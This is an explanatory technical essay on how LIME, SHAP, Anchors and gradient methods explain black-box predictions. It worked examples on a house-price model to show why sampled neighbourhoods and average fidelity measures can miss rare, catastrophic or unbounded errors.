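# Whether local explanations of black-box models can detect catastrophic or unbounded errors

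## How local explanations of a black-box model are computed

A machine-learning model learns from past examples to turn an input, such as the details of a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of default. The most accurate models are often too complicated for a person to follow. A random forest may average the predictions of a thousand decision trees, and a deep neural network may pass its input through millions of learned numbers. Explainable machine learning is research on making such models intelligible. One popular family of methods is called local post-hoc explanation. These methods are local because they explain the output for one input at a time, such as one applicant's score, and post-hoc because they are applied after training and leave the model unchanged.

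*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, probably the best-known local explanation method, to help people decide whether to trust a single prediction, or a whole model before its release. Exposing errors that are rare, very large or unbounded is much harder. Whether a method can do this depends first on which inputs it queries and what it computes from the model's outputs.

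Most local explanation methods need only black-box access, which means the analyst can submit any input x to the model f and read the output f(x), but uses nothing else about the model, such as its weights or source code. In the LIME library, the user supplies a prediction function that takes rows of data and returns predictions, and the explainer uses the model only through that function. The same explainer therefore works on a random forest, a neural network or a spreadsheet formula.

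Local explanation methods describe a black-box model f only near one input, using something much simpler than f. LIME uses a second model g, called the surrogate, which is usually a weighted sum of a few features. The explainer makes altered copies of the input, runs f on each one, and fits g to the outputs. The distribution of the altered copies is called the neighbourhood. A difference between g's output and f's is an infidelity in the explanation, and it can occur whether or not f's output is correct.

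A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose a model estimates house prices, in thousands of euros, from floor area in square metres and age in years:

f(area, age) = 40 + 3 · area − 0.5 · age

This formula is short enough to understand without an explainer, so readers can use it to check what the explainers return. The prediction to explain is for a 10-year-old house of 120 m², for which the model outputs 40 + 360 − 5 = 395.

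### LIME on a table of data

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of f at x as the solution of an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

Here G is the class of permitted surrogates, in practice linear models. Each z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a simplified version of z written as a string of ones and zeros. L is the sum of squared differences between the surrogate's and the model's outputs, weighted by πₓ(z), which is larger for copies close to x. Ω(g) penalises complexity. For a linear g, it can be the number of features with a non-zero weight, or a ban on more than K such features.

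The meaning of the ones and zeros depends on the data. For text, a one keeps a word and a zero deletes it. For images, a one keeps a patch of similar pixels and a zero greys it out. Tables of numbers have no natural "off" position, so the library sorts the numbers into bins. Its default settings matter because they differ from what the word "local" implies.

By default, the software splits each numerical column at the quartiles of the training data, giving four bins with about a quarter of the training rows in each. If the cuts fall at 60, 90 and 130 m² for area and at 12, 30 and 50 years for age, the example house is in the third area bin (90 to 130 m²) and the first age bin (up to 12 years). In the simplified version of any other house, a feature is one if its value falls in the same bin as the example house's, and zero otherwise.

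LIME next draws the altered rows, 5,000 by default. For each column, it picks a bin with probability equal to the share of training rows in that bin, then draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The outermost edges are the smallest and largest values in the training data, so no drawn house can be larger than the largest one in the training set. LIME draws each column separately, so it can produce combinations that no real row has. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyzes this sampling procedure in detail.

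A draw lands in the house's own area bin about one time in four, as often as in any other bin, because the procedure does not centre the draws on the house being explained. In the source file *lime tabular*, the first of the 5,000 rows is the explained row itself, with its true values, and only the rest are random. The option `sample_around_instance` centres the draws on the explained row, but it is off by default, and in the code it works only if the user has also switched off binning. If binning and this option are both off, LIME draws from a bell curve around the average of the training data.

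The software then queries f on all 5,000 rows and stores the outputs. Closeness enters only now, through the weights. LIME measures the distance D between the two strings of ones and zeros, so that D² is simply the number of features whose bin has changed, and sets

πₓ(z) = exp( −D² / 2σ² ), with σ = 0.75 · √d

for a table with d columns. (Garreau and von Luxburg print the width as √(0.75d), which is slightly larger; the documentation and the code agree on 0.75√d.) With two columns, a row that shares both bins with the example house has weight 1, a row that shares one has weight 0.64, and a row that shares neither has weight 0.41. That lowest figure does not depend on the number of columns: when all d bins have changed, D² equals d and the d cancels. A row with nothing in common with the explained one, bin for bin, still counts about two fifths as much as a row that matches it everywhere.

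Finally, LIME fits a weighted linear regression of the stored outputs on the ones and zeros. By default it uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild pull of the coefficients towards zero. If the table has many columns, LIME first selects which to keep, at most ten by default. The user receives a list of bins with their coefficients and the R² of the fit, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs on the altered rows that the surrogate reproduces. The whole process is quick if the model is fast. Ribeiro and colleagues report under 3 seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 samples, and about 10 minutes for one prediction of Inception, an image-recognition network.

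Garreau and von Luxburg prove that as the number of draws grows, LIME's coefficients for the house converge to values that can be calculated from LIME's settings and averages of the model's output. Because this model only adds up separate effects, each feature's coefficient converges to the feature's average effect inside the house's own bin minus its average effect over the other three bins, regardless of the distance weights.

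Suppose the draws in the four area bins average 50, 75, 110 and 145 m². The house's bin averages 110 and the other three average 90, so the coefficient for "area between 90 and 130 m²" is 3 × (110 − 90) = +60. If the age bins average 5, 20, 40 and 75 years, the coefficient for "age up to 12 years" is −0.5 × (5 − 45) = +20. The intercept, which is the surrogate's output for a house in neither of these bins, is 287.5.

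The surrogate gives 287.5 + 60 + 20 = 367.5 for a house on which the model's output is 395. Both the model and the surrogate are linear, but binning makes them differ by 27.5 at the point being explained. The surrogate uses only the fact that the house is between 90 and 130 m², a bin whose houses average 110 m², and not its actual size of 120 m². A new house of 95 m² falls in the same two bins, so it gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, although the model's output for it is about 70 thousand euros lower.

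### SHAP

SHAP instead divides among the features the gap between the model's output for this house and its average output. It uses the Shapley value, a long-established method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the Shapley value together with LIME and several other methods in one framework.

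To treat features as players, one has to say what the model's output would be if only some features were "present". A model of house prices cannot run on an area alone; it needs an age as well. The interventional version of SHAP fills the gap with values from a background sample, a set of reference rows that the user usually takes from the training data. For a set S of present features, the value function is

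v(S) = average over background rows X of f( x_S, X_rest )

The value of a feature set S is the model's average output over the background rows, where each query keeps the explained input's values for the features in S and takes all the others from a background row. This value is the average prediction when S is empty and f(x) when S contains every feature.

An observational version instead averages only over rows that resemble x in the features of S. If large houses in some city tend to be new, the observational version gives area some of the credit for newness, while the interventional version does not. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the observational average, but to make it computable they assume that the features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*,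 call the two the most natural and common choices. The interventional version is practical because it needs only queries to the model, but many of those queries use hybrid rows that combine values from the explained input with values from another row.

The contribution of feature j is the change in v when j joins the features already present, and this change can depend on which ones are there. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the features could join:

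φⱼ = Σ over S without j of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

Because the changes along any one order add up to the whole distance from v(∅) to f(x), so do the averages. This is the sum rule, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − average prediction

Only one way of assigning the numbers satisfies the sum rule and two further conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets zero. The second, called consistency, is that a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

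If the background sample for the house example averages 95 m² and 35 years, the same as the averages over the four bins above, the average prediction is 40 + 285 − 17.5 = 307.5. Fixing the area at 120 while the age still varies over the background raises this by 75, to 382.5. Fixing the age at 10 as well adds 12.5, giving 395. The contributions are the same in the other order, because each feature of a linear model contributes its slope times its distance from the average, which is 3 × (120 − 95) for area and −0.5 × (10 − 35) for age. Lundberg and Lee state this as a corollary, but they print the model's constant term, here 40, as the starting value, and the sum rule holds only if that value is the average prediction, 307.5.

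| | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 287.5 | 307.5 |
| Area | +60 | +75 |
| Age | +20 | +12.5 |
| Total | 367.5 | 395 |
| Model's output f(x) | 395 | 395 |

Both columns are correct by their methods' definitions, but they measure different things. LIME's +60 compares houses in one area bin with houses in the others, while SHAP's +75 compares this house's area with the background. The SHAP column adds up to f(x) by construction, and would do so for any model. It also depends on the choice of background. If the reference houses averaged 10 years of age, the attribution for age would be zero, even though the model and the house were unchanged. Neither column includes the house's actual sale price.

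The order in which features are fixed matters when they interact. Suppose the model also adds a premium of 40 for houses that are both larger than 90 m² and no more than 12 years old. The example house qualifies, so its output rises to 435. If half of the background houses are large enough and a quarter are new enough, independently of each other, one in eight gets the premium and the average prediction rises by 5, to 312.5. Area now contributes 80 if it is fixed first and 95 if it is fixed last, because fixing the area guarantees the premium only if the age is already fixed. SHAP uses the average, 87.5. Age contributes 27.5 if it is fixed first and 42.5 if it is fixed last, for an average of 35. The two attributions sum to 122.5, which is 435 − 312.5, as the rule requires. LIME also has to split the premium between two coefficients, which come out at roughly +69 for area and +42 for age.

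With two features there are four sets S to evaluate. With ten there are 1,024, and against a background of 100 rows the exact computation takes about 100,000 queries for one explanation. Explainers for arbitrary models therefore estimate. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose for this purpose, turns the problem into a weighted linear regression like LIME's, with ones for present features and zeros for absent ones. The weights do not come from a distance. A set with |S| of the d features present gets the weight

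(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) counts the sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or of nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. For the empty and the full set the formula divides by zero, and the infinite weight forces the surrogate through the average prediction and through f(x) exactly, which is how the sum rule survives the estimation. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's own weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not recover the Shapley values, so that LIME has to violate the sum rule or consistency.

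### Anchors and gradients

Anchors, a 2018 method by LIME's creators, returns a rule instead of a list of weights. The rule, called an anchor, is a set of conditions that the explained input meets. The claim is that other inputs meeting these conditions will mostly get the same output from the model. Anchors suits models that output a class. Suppose the original house model, without the premium, labels a house "expensive" whenever f exceeds 285. A candidate anchor for the example house is "area over 90 m²".

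Two numbers describe a rule A:

precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A

coverage(A) = probability that z meets A

Precision and coverage are both probabilities over some distribution of inputs z, so they depend on that distribution as SHAP depends on its background. The rule "area over 90 m²" has a coverage of one half if half of the houses are that large. Its precision is below 100%, because the output for a house of 91 m² that is 80 years old is only 273. Adding the condition "age up to 50 years" raises the precision to 100%, because the output is then always above 40 + 270 − 25 = 285. The coverage drops to three eighths if area and age are independent.

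The search starts from a rule without conditions and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. Since f is a black box, the algorithm has to estimate each rule's precision by drawing inputs that meet the rule and querying the model on them. It draws more inputs for candidates that are hard to tell apart, and stops when a statistical bound puts the precision above a threshold, commonly 95%, with high probability. Among the rules that pass, it prefers the one with the largest coverage. Precision, like the fit of a surrogate, measures agreement with the model's own output, so a rule can have perfect precision even when the model's label is wrong.

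Gradient explanations are the most local. The gradient of f at x gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. For the house it is (3, −0.5), meaning that the output rises by 3,000 euros per extra square metre and falls by 500 euros per extra year. Software for neural networks computes gradients from the model's internals, but with black-box access one can approximate them by changing each feature slightly in turn and dividing the change in output by the change in the feature. Since raw gradients can be noisy, a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over slightly disturbed copies of the input. Another variant, integrated gradients, adds them up along a path from a reference input to x. Günther and colleagues class LIME itself as an approximate gradient method. The linear example shows why, since LIME's +60 is the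 slope of 3 multiplied by the 20 m² between the house's bin and the rest. The premium of 40 changes LIME's coefficients and SHAP's attributions but not the gradient at this house, because a small enough step from 120 m² and 10 years neither gains nor loses the premium.

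## What counts as a catastrophic or unbounded error, and as detecting one

Suppose the example house sold for 250, in thousands of euros. The model's output of 395 is then wrong by 145, however well an explanation matches that output. Now suppose it sold for 395. The model is exactly right, but LIME's surrogate is still off by 27.5. With y for the true value, the two gaps are

prediction error = | f(x) − y |

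infidelity = | g(x) − f(x) |

Anyone who can query the model can compute the infidelity. The prediction error also requires y.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured both gaps on the same neural networks. The surrogates were linear models fitted to a network's outputs over a whole dataset, not around one input, but the distinction is the same. In a synthetic task, the true values followed x · sin(x) plus a little noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values, but the linear surrogate's R² against the network was about zero, which is no better than predicting a constant.

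Eshbaugh found the opposite case with Californian house prices, after training a network on the middle 80% of the income distribution and testing it on the top tenth. The network's root-mean-square error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) rose from 0.519 to 0.927, but the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so monitoring fidelity alone would not have revealed the increase. In the top tenth, the surrogate's predictions were closer to the true prices than the network's were. This can happen because the surrogate's error, g(x) − y, is the sum of g(x) − f(x) and f(x) − y, which partly cancel when their signs differ.

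### Errors above a limit

A catastrophic error is a prediction error whose size or cost exceeds a limit τ, which somebody has to set:

| f(x) − y | > τ, or C( f(x), y ) > τ

The limit depends on what the model is for. Errors of 100,000 euros may be acceptable for a property website but unacceptable for a bank that lends 90% of the estimated value. The cost C can also differ between overestimates and underestimates. If the bank lends 355.5 on the example house and the borrower defaults, the bank loses 105.5 if the house sells for 250. With an underestimate of the same size, the bank at worst loses a customer.

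Once τ is fixed, the inputs with catastrophic errors form the failure region, and the failure mass p is the probability that one draw from a stated distribution lands there. By this definition p can be large, but the difficult cases are those where it is small. Checking a handful of predictions will expose a model that fails on half of its inputs.

Classifying errors only by whether they exceed a limit also leaves out how far they exceed it, so two models with the same failure mass can do very different amounts of damage. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) argues that for some quantities, disasters have no typical size. If losses follow a bell curve, those above a high limit K average only slightly more than K. If losses are fat-tailed, meaning that the probability of a loss above K shrinks only like K^(−α), those above K average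 α/(α − 1) times K, however high K is. For α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses in an illustration, that is about 7.7 times the limit.

### Errors without a maximum

The prediction error is unbounded over a set of inputs if, for every number M, some input in the set has an error larger than M. There is then no maximum error. Much more often, the error has a maximum that nobody knows. A model that prices only houses of up to 1,000 m² may well have a largest error, but finding it would require true prices for houses that have never been on the market. Taleb notes that analysts treat the number of victims of a catastrophe as open-ended, although it has a very high upper limit. Restricting the permitted inputs can ensure that a maximum exists, but it does not reveal its value. Searching for large errors gives only a lower bound on the maximum.

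The house model is linear, so it adds 3,000 euros for every extra square metre, however large the house. If the prices of very large houses really rise by only 2,000 euros per square metre, the error eventually grows by 1,000 euros with each extra square metre and passes any limit. If they rise by 3,000 euros, the error does not grow.

Rectified linear units (ReLUs) pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that the outputs of ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin outside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) work through a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its slope near the upper edge is about 6, so it continues roughly as 6x − 9. That line falls short of x² by (x − 3)², which is 9 at x = 6 and 9,409 at x = 100. A ReLU network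 trained on |x| extrapolates with almost no error, because |x| is also linear outside the training range. Whether the error is unbounded therefore depends on both the model f and the true function y, and can't be determined from f alone. Rocha and colleagues claim divergence only for regression networks with unlimited outputs and no normalisation layers, since the outputs of other networks often approach a constant.

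Random forests give constant predictions outside their training data by design. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) explains that each prediction is a weighted average of training values, so it cannot fall outside their range. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a forest predicted the same radius for one planet at every stellar temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures colder than any in the training data. *ForeCal* (2024) says that boosted trees, which add up corrections from many small trees, can predict beyond the range of the training values. But a finite set of trees has finitely many possible outputs, so its predictions are still bounded.

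A model with bounded output can still make unbounded errors. If the most expensive house in the training data sold for 900, a random forest never predicts more than 900, so it is wrong by at least 19,100 on an estate worth 20,000. In *TabularMath*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on computed tables in which nearly every held-out answer was larger than all the training answers. Four tree ensembles got between 0.0% and 0.2% of the held-out answers right. The error of another network, built from sigmoid units, also grows without limit on x², although Rocha and colleagues call it bounded. Because sigmoid outputs flatten out, the network's output levels off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, while x² keeps growing. They also warn that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an output that visibly diverges.

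For a classifier, the limit has to apply to the cost of an error rather than its size. If the score and the true label both lie between 0 and 1, no prediction error can exceed 1. A fraud detector that gives a fraudulent transfer a score of 0.02 makes an error of 0.98 whether the transfer is for 200 euros or 200 million. Taleb describes a trader who expected the market to rise but bet on a fall, because a fall, though less likely, could be very large. The cost of an error may depend on facts that are not among the model's inputs, such as the amount of the transfer.

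### Flagging, finding and excluding

"Detecting" an error can mean marking a given prediction as wrong (flagging), locating an input on which the model fails (finding), or showing that the model does not fail on any input in a region (excluding). Success at one does not imply success at the others.

Flagging an error requires information about the true value at that input, either y itself or something that correlates with errors. When failures are rare, that information has to be very accurate. Suppose one prediction in 10,000 is catastrophically wrong, and a warning system catches 99% of these while raising a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million predictions, it flags 99 of the 100 failures and 9,999 other predictions, so fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct.

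Finding a failure requires a search that reaches the failure region and someone who can establish the true value there. One confirmed case is enough, even if it is atypical. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, since it may have missed a failure region.

Excluding errors larger than τ in a region R means showing that |f(x) − y| ≤ τ for every input x in R. If R contains infinitely many inputs, no finite number of correct predictions proves this, because f or y could jump between the tested points. A proof needs limits on how much the model's output and the true value can change between those points. The limit on the output may come from the model's structure, but the limit on the true value has to come from knowledge of the subject, such as how house prices vary with area.

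### The argument from missing truth

All three tasks refer to y, which is missing from the ingredients of a local explanation. For flagging, this leads to a short argument:

1. An explainer computes its explanation from the model f, the input x and a sampler that supplies the altered inputs.
2. Two possible worlds can have the same f, x and sampler but different true values y.
3. The explainer then produces the same explanation in both worlds, given the same random draws.
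4. Any rule that flags errors on the basis of the explanation alone gives the same verdict in both. If the prediction is right in one world and catastrophically wrong in the other, the verdict is mistaken in one of them.

No one can detect an error from an explanation without outside knowledge of the actual situation. The example house might sell for 395, or for 100 because of a planned motorway that the model has no feature for. In both cases, SHAP attributes +75 to area and +12.5 to age.

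The second premise could be challenged because f is not independent of the truth. The model learned from real sale prices, and the background rows usually come from the same data. If houses like this one had always sold for 100, training would probably have produced a different model. But the prediction f(x) already reflects what the model learned. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that the model contains nothing that could improve its own prediction for x. They prove that an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve a person's understanding of model error if that person sees the prediction and has no intuitions about the task. Their example is an alien who knows no human language and looks at a classifier of news topics. An explanation that highlights "basketball" teaches the alien that the model connects this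 string of characters with sport, but it does not help the alien judge whether the article is about sport.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reach a similar result through decision theory. They consider an ideal agent who knows how inputs, predictions and true states go together statistically, and who always takes the action with the best expected result. If R is the agent's expected performance, then

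R(input, prediction, explanation) = R(input, prediction)

because the explanation is a function of the input and the prediction, and processing information cannot add to it. Real people are not ideal agents. Guo and colleagues accept that an explanation may help them use information that they already have but cannot extract unaided.

LIME also queries f on thousands of other inputs. If these outputs showed the estimate jumping from 395 to 4,000 when the area grew by one square metre, most people would suspect a mistake because they know that real prices do not jump like that. This is outside knowledge, even though it is ordinary. Sometimes the output alone is enough to reveal an error. The house model returns −30 for a 200-year-old hut of 10 m², and anyone can reject a negative price without a sale price or an explanation.

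One reply is that the people who receive explanations know something about the subject. According to Chen and colleagues, an expert can judge relevance, for instance that race should not be used to predict reoffending, or mechanism, for instance that more education should not raise the predicted risk. Either judgement can expose a bad prediction that looked unremarkable without an explanation. This is probably the best argument for using local explanations to detect errors, though studies of how people perform with them have given mixed results.

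The reply is sound, but the argument's conclusion still holds, because the flag depends on both the explanation's description of f and the expert's beliefs about the truth. An expert who knows y can compare it with f(x) and needs no explanation. The explanation is useful when the expert does not know y but knows something about how it should depend on the input. For a very unusual input, the expert may know little about that too, since the expert, like the model, has seen few such cases.

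The reader's knowledge can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues first describe the word "Chicago" as something a sensible reader would not use to spot fake hotel reviews. They later explain that it was a real clue in one dataset because the fake reviews were about hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who trusted the first intuition would have flagged correct predictions. Presenting the explanation better does not help if no one supplies the missing knowledge; *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that missing information cannot be "fixed" in hindsight.

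Chen and colleagues also suggest adding information based on true values to the explanation, such as that the model is 90% accurate on labelled reviews in which "Chicago" was important. The first premise then no longer holds, because the explainer uses true values. This is a good idea for common errors, but if a failure occurs in one in 10,000 cases, a set of 1,000 labelled cases has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

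### Average, quantile and maximum infidelity

An expert's knowledge could in principle reach beyond a single prediction. Suppose the surrogate stays within ε of the model throughout a region, and an expert can vouch that the surrogate stays within δ of the truth there. Then, for every input in the region,

| f(x) − y | ≤ | f(x) − g(x) | + | g(x) − y | ≤ ε + δ

and this excludes every error larger than ε + δ. A person can plausibly check a short linear formula against what is known about house prices, which is hopeless for a thousand decision trees. But the ε in this inequality is the maximum infidelity over the region, and an average cannot take its place.

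Suppose a surrogate matches a house-price model exactly except in one ten-thousandth of the neighbourhood, where the model's output is higher by 1,000, or a million euros. Elsewhere the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 100. The usual measures, computed over the whole neighbourhood, are as follows.

| Measure of infidelity | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap | 0.1 |
| RMSE | 10 |
| R² of surrogate against model | 0.99 |
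| 99% quantile of the gap | 0 |
| Maximum gap | 1,000 |

An RMSE of 10 limits how common large gaps can be. By Chebyshev's inequality, gaps of at least t occur in at most RMSE²/t² of the neighbourhood. That still allows gaps of 100 in 1% of the neighbourhood, or gaps of 1,000 in one ten-thousandth of it, as in this example. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reaches the same result by splitting the expected loss F. If a part A of the distribution has probability P(A) and average loss R, then F is P(A) · R plus the contribution from everywhere else, so R can be as large as F/P(A). In this example, that is 10,000 times the overall average.

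Another weakness of R² is that it measures errors relative to the spread of the values. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a predictor that is always one unit too high. Its R² is 1 − 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the targets, so with σ = 100 it scores 0.9999 although every prediction is wrong. They are discussing prediction error, but the arithmetic is the same for a surrogate.

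A quantile shows more clearly what it leaves out. A 99% quantile of 5 means that the gap is at most 5 in 99% of the neighbourhood but could be arbitrarily large in the remaining 1%. The maximum covers the whole neighbourhood but is hard to obtain, because the largest gap in a sample is only a lower bound, and an upper bound requires assumptions about the model or access to its structure.

Recent evaluations still mostly report averages. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) scored LIME by its fidelity within a small radius of each input and then averaged over the inputs. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity for regression as the mean squared gap between the model and the local surrogates. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* uses the expected loss over the entire distribution and describes this measure as common. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*,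 Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) compute an R² over the altered copies of each input and then take the mean over the dataset. If 999 inputs score 0.95 and one scores zero, the reported mean is still 0.949.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, proposed a LIME variant with a piecewise linear surrogate and compared it with LIME and another variant, LEMON, on five datasets. For each explained input they drew 50,000 fresh samples, computed the RMSE between surrogate and model, and averaged the results over all inputs. The new method's RMSE was 32% lower than LEMON's on average. Such averages can reveal a surrogate that is bad everywhere. For a neural network on breast-cancer data, whose outputs are probabilities, LIME at its default width had an RMSE of 0.985, against 0.287 for the new method. They also report how much the RMSE varies between inputs, but they give neither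 a quantile nor a maximum of the individual gaps between surrogate and model. The maximum would have been a stricter test, and they could have computed it from the same 50,000 samples without querying the model again.

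## Why a sampled neighbourhood can miss a rare failure

LIME includes the explained input in its sample, so it always queries a failure that lies exactly there. If the failure lies a short distance away, one of the random draws has to land on it. Let p be the probability that a single draw lands in the failure region. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

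probability that all n draws miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, n has to be large enough to bring this down to 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Suppose a house-price model uses ten numerical features and fails only when three of them, such as plot size, distance to the nearest station and year of the last renovation, all fall in narrow ranges. Suppose also that 2% of LIME's draws for each of these features fall in its range. Because LIME draws each feature separately, the chance that a sample falls in all three ranges is 0.02³ = 0.000008, or 8 in a million. The default 5,000 samples would all miss the failure region about 96% of the time, and LIME would need about 374,000 samples for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

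| Probability p of a hit per draw | Chance that 5,000 draws all miss | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | 30,000 |
| 8 in a million | 96% | 374,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.5% | 3,000,000 |

This p depends on the sampler, and it can differ greatly from the share of real houses on which the model fails. If the three ranges describe one large housing estate, they occur together in reality, and the estate might account for 2% of all sales, which is 2,500 times the sampler's p.

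Explaining many predictions makes it more likely that some samples will land in the failure region. A bank that explains 1,000 predictions draws 5 million samples. By default, LIME samples from the same distribution whichever house it explains, so about 40 of these samples land in the failure region. Whether anyone notices the failure depends on how the explainer uses those samples.

### What a single hit does to the explanation

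Suppose one of the 5,000 draws does hit the failure, and the model's output there is too high by E. Assume also that the surrogate would otherwise fit every row exactly and that the model's other outputs have a standard deviation of 100. The three ranges lie in the explained house's own bins, so LIME treats the failing house as similar to the explained house in those features. The table compares an error of 100, which is 100,000 euros, with an error of 1,000,000, which is a billion euros. It weights all rows equally, but LIME's actual weights would change the results by less than a factor of two.

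| One hit among 5,000 draws | Error of 100 | Error of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute gap before refitting | 0.02 | 200 |
| RMSE before refitting | 1.4 | 14,142 |
| R² | 0.9998 | about 0 |
| Change in a coefficient if the hit shares the explained house's bin | +0.08 | +800 |
| Change in a coefficient if it does not | −0.03 | −267 |
| Largest single gap | about 100 | about 1,000,000 |

About 1,250 of the 5,000 rows share the explained house's bin for any given feature. The feature's coefficient is again a difference between two averages, here the average over those rows minus the average over the other 3,750. A hit among the 1,250 raises the coefficient by E/1,250, while a hit among the other rows lowers it by E/3,750.

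The smaller error barely affects the fit, although 100,000 euros could be catastrophic for a mortgage lender. Checking the largest gap between the surrogate and the model would not reveal the error either, because ordinary gaps can be larger. In the earlier example with two features, LIME's surrogate is 165 too low for a 5-year-old house of 145 m², purely because of the binning.

The larger error ruins the fit, but the explanation does not show which three features cause the failure. Their coefficients each rise by 800, and so does the coefficient of any other feature for which the failing row falls in the same bin as the explained house. On average, this happens for about two of the remaining seven features. The other coefficients fall by 267. An R² near zero is a warning, but it has more common causes, such as a strongly curved model.

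A second run of LIME would probably not show the problem, since 96% of runs miss the failure. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) lists such disagreement between runs among the known defects of LIME and SHAP, and mentions that others have tried to fix it by averaging several explanations. Averaging 25 runs would shrink a single jump of +800 to +32. A user who expects LIME to be noisy has little reason to suspect that the model has failed.

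Rare categories are an exception. Suppose each of the three conditions were a category that appears in only 2% of the draws, such as a thatched roof, and the explained house had none of them. Only about 100 rows would differ from the explained house in any one of these features, so a hit would lower each of the three coefficients by 10,000, enough to make them stand out clearly from the rest.

In every case, LIME has already queried the model on the failing row and can compute the surrogate's output for it, so the information needed to locate the larger error is available. Keeping the row with the largest gap between the two outputs would require no further queries. It would identify the failing house exactly, because refitting the surrogate removes at most about 1% of the gap. Across the bank's 1,000 explanations, this would produce a list that includes about 40 failing houses. Someone would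 still have to judge whether the model is wrong about each one, but that is easy when it values a house at a billion euros.

An average gap can also be misleading because the true average is infinite. Suppose a feature u lies between 0 and 1, the sampler draws it evenly, and the model's output exceeds the surrogate's by 1/√u. A model could behave like this if it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero. The squared gap is then 1/u, and its average is

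∫₀¹ (1/u) du = ∞

because the part of the integral from ε to 1 equals ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Yet each draw has a finite gap, so the average over any finite sample is finite too. It is typically around 10 for 5,000 draws and around 17 for 5 million. Neither number looks alarming, and the growth is too slow for anyone to notice by doubling the sample.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that LIME's coefficients converge, but the proof assumes that the model's outputs stay below some constant C, so it does not cover a model with unbounded outputs. For large C, the number of draws the theorem requires grows with C², so if the largest possible output becomes a thousand times larger, the theorem requires a million times as many draws for the same accuracy. This number is only sufficient, so LIME may converge with fewer draws, but a rare and enormous output is the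 kind of case in which it does not.

### Failures that no number of draws can reach

If the sampler never draws from the failure region, p is zero, and the probability that all n samples miss the failure, (1 − p)ⁿ, is 1 for every n. With its default settings for tabular data, LIME never samples a feature value outside that feature's range in the training data, so it always misses failures that require such a value.

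A failure inside those limits may be just as hard to reach in practice. Suppose the top area bin contains 250 training houses. Of these, 249 average 145 m² with a standard deviation of 10, and the other is a mansion of 1,000 m². The bin extends to 1,000 m², but LIME draws from a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation of the whole bin, about 148 and 55. Fewer than one draw in ten billion exceeds 500 m². The sampler therefore almost never produces a house like the mansion, although the training data contain one. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* mentions finance as a field where such bell curves fit poorly, and suggests distributions with heavier tails. It says that no known implementation of tabular LIME used them.

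Interventional SHAP queries the model only on hybrids of the explained input and one background row. When the explained house lies outside all three narrow ranges, a hybrid can trigger the failure only if its background row lies inside all three. If each of the 100 background rows is as likely to do so as one of LIME's draws, the chance that at least one does is 0.08%. If none does, SHAP will miss the failure even if it evaluates all 1,024 sets of features against all 100 rows.

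If a background row does lie in the failure region, SHAP identifies the right features. The failure raises the average prediction by E/100, and the three features share this equally, so each attribution falls by E/300. For the billion-euro error, that is a shift of −3,333 each. But the user does not learn which background row caused the shift.

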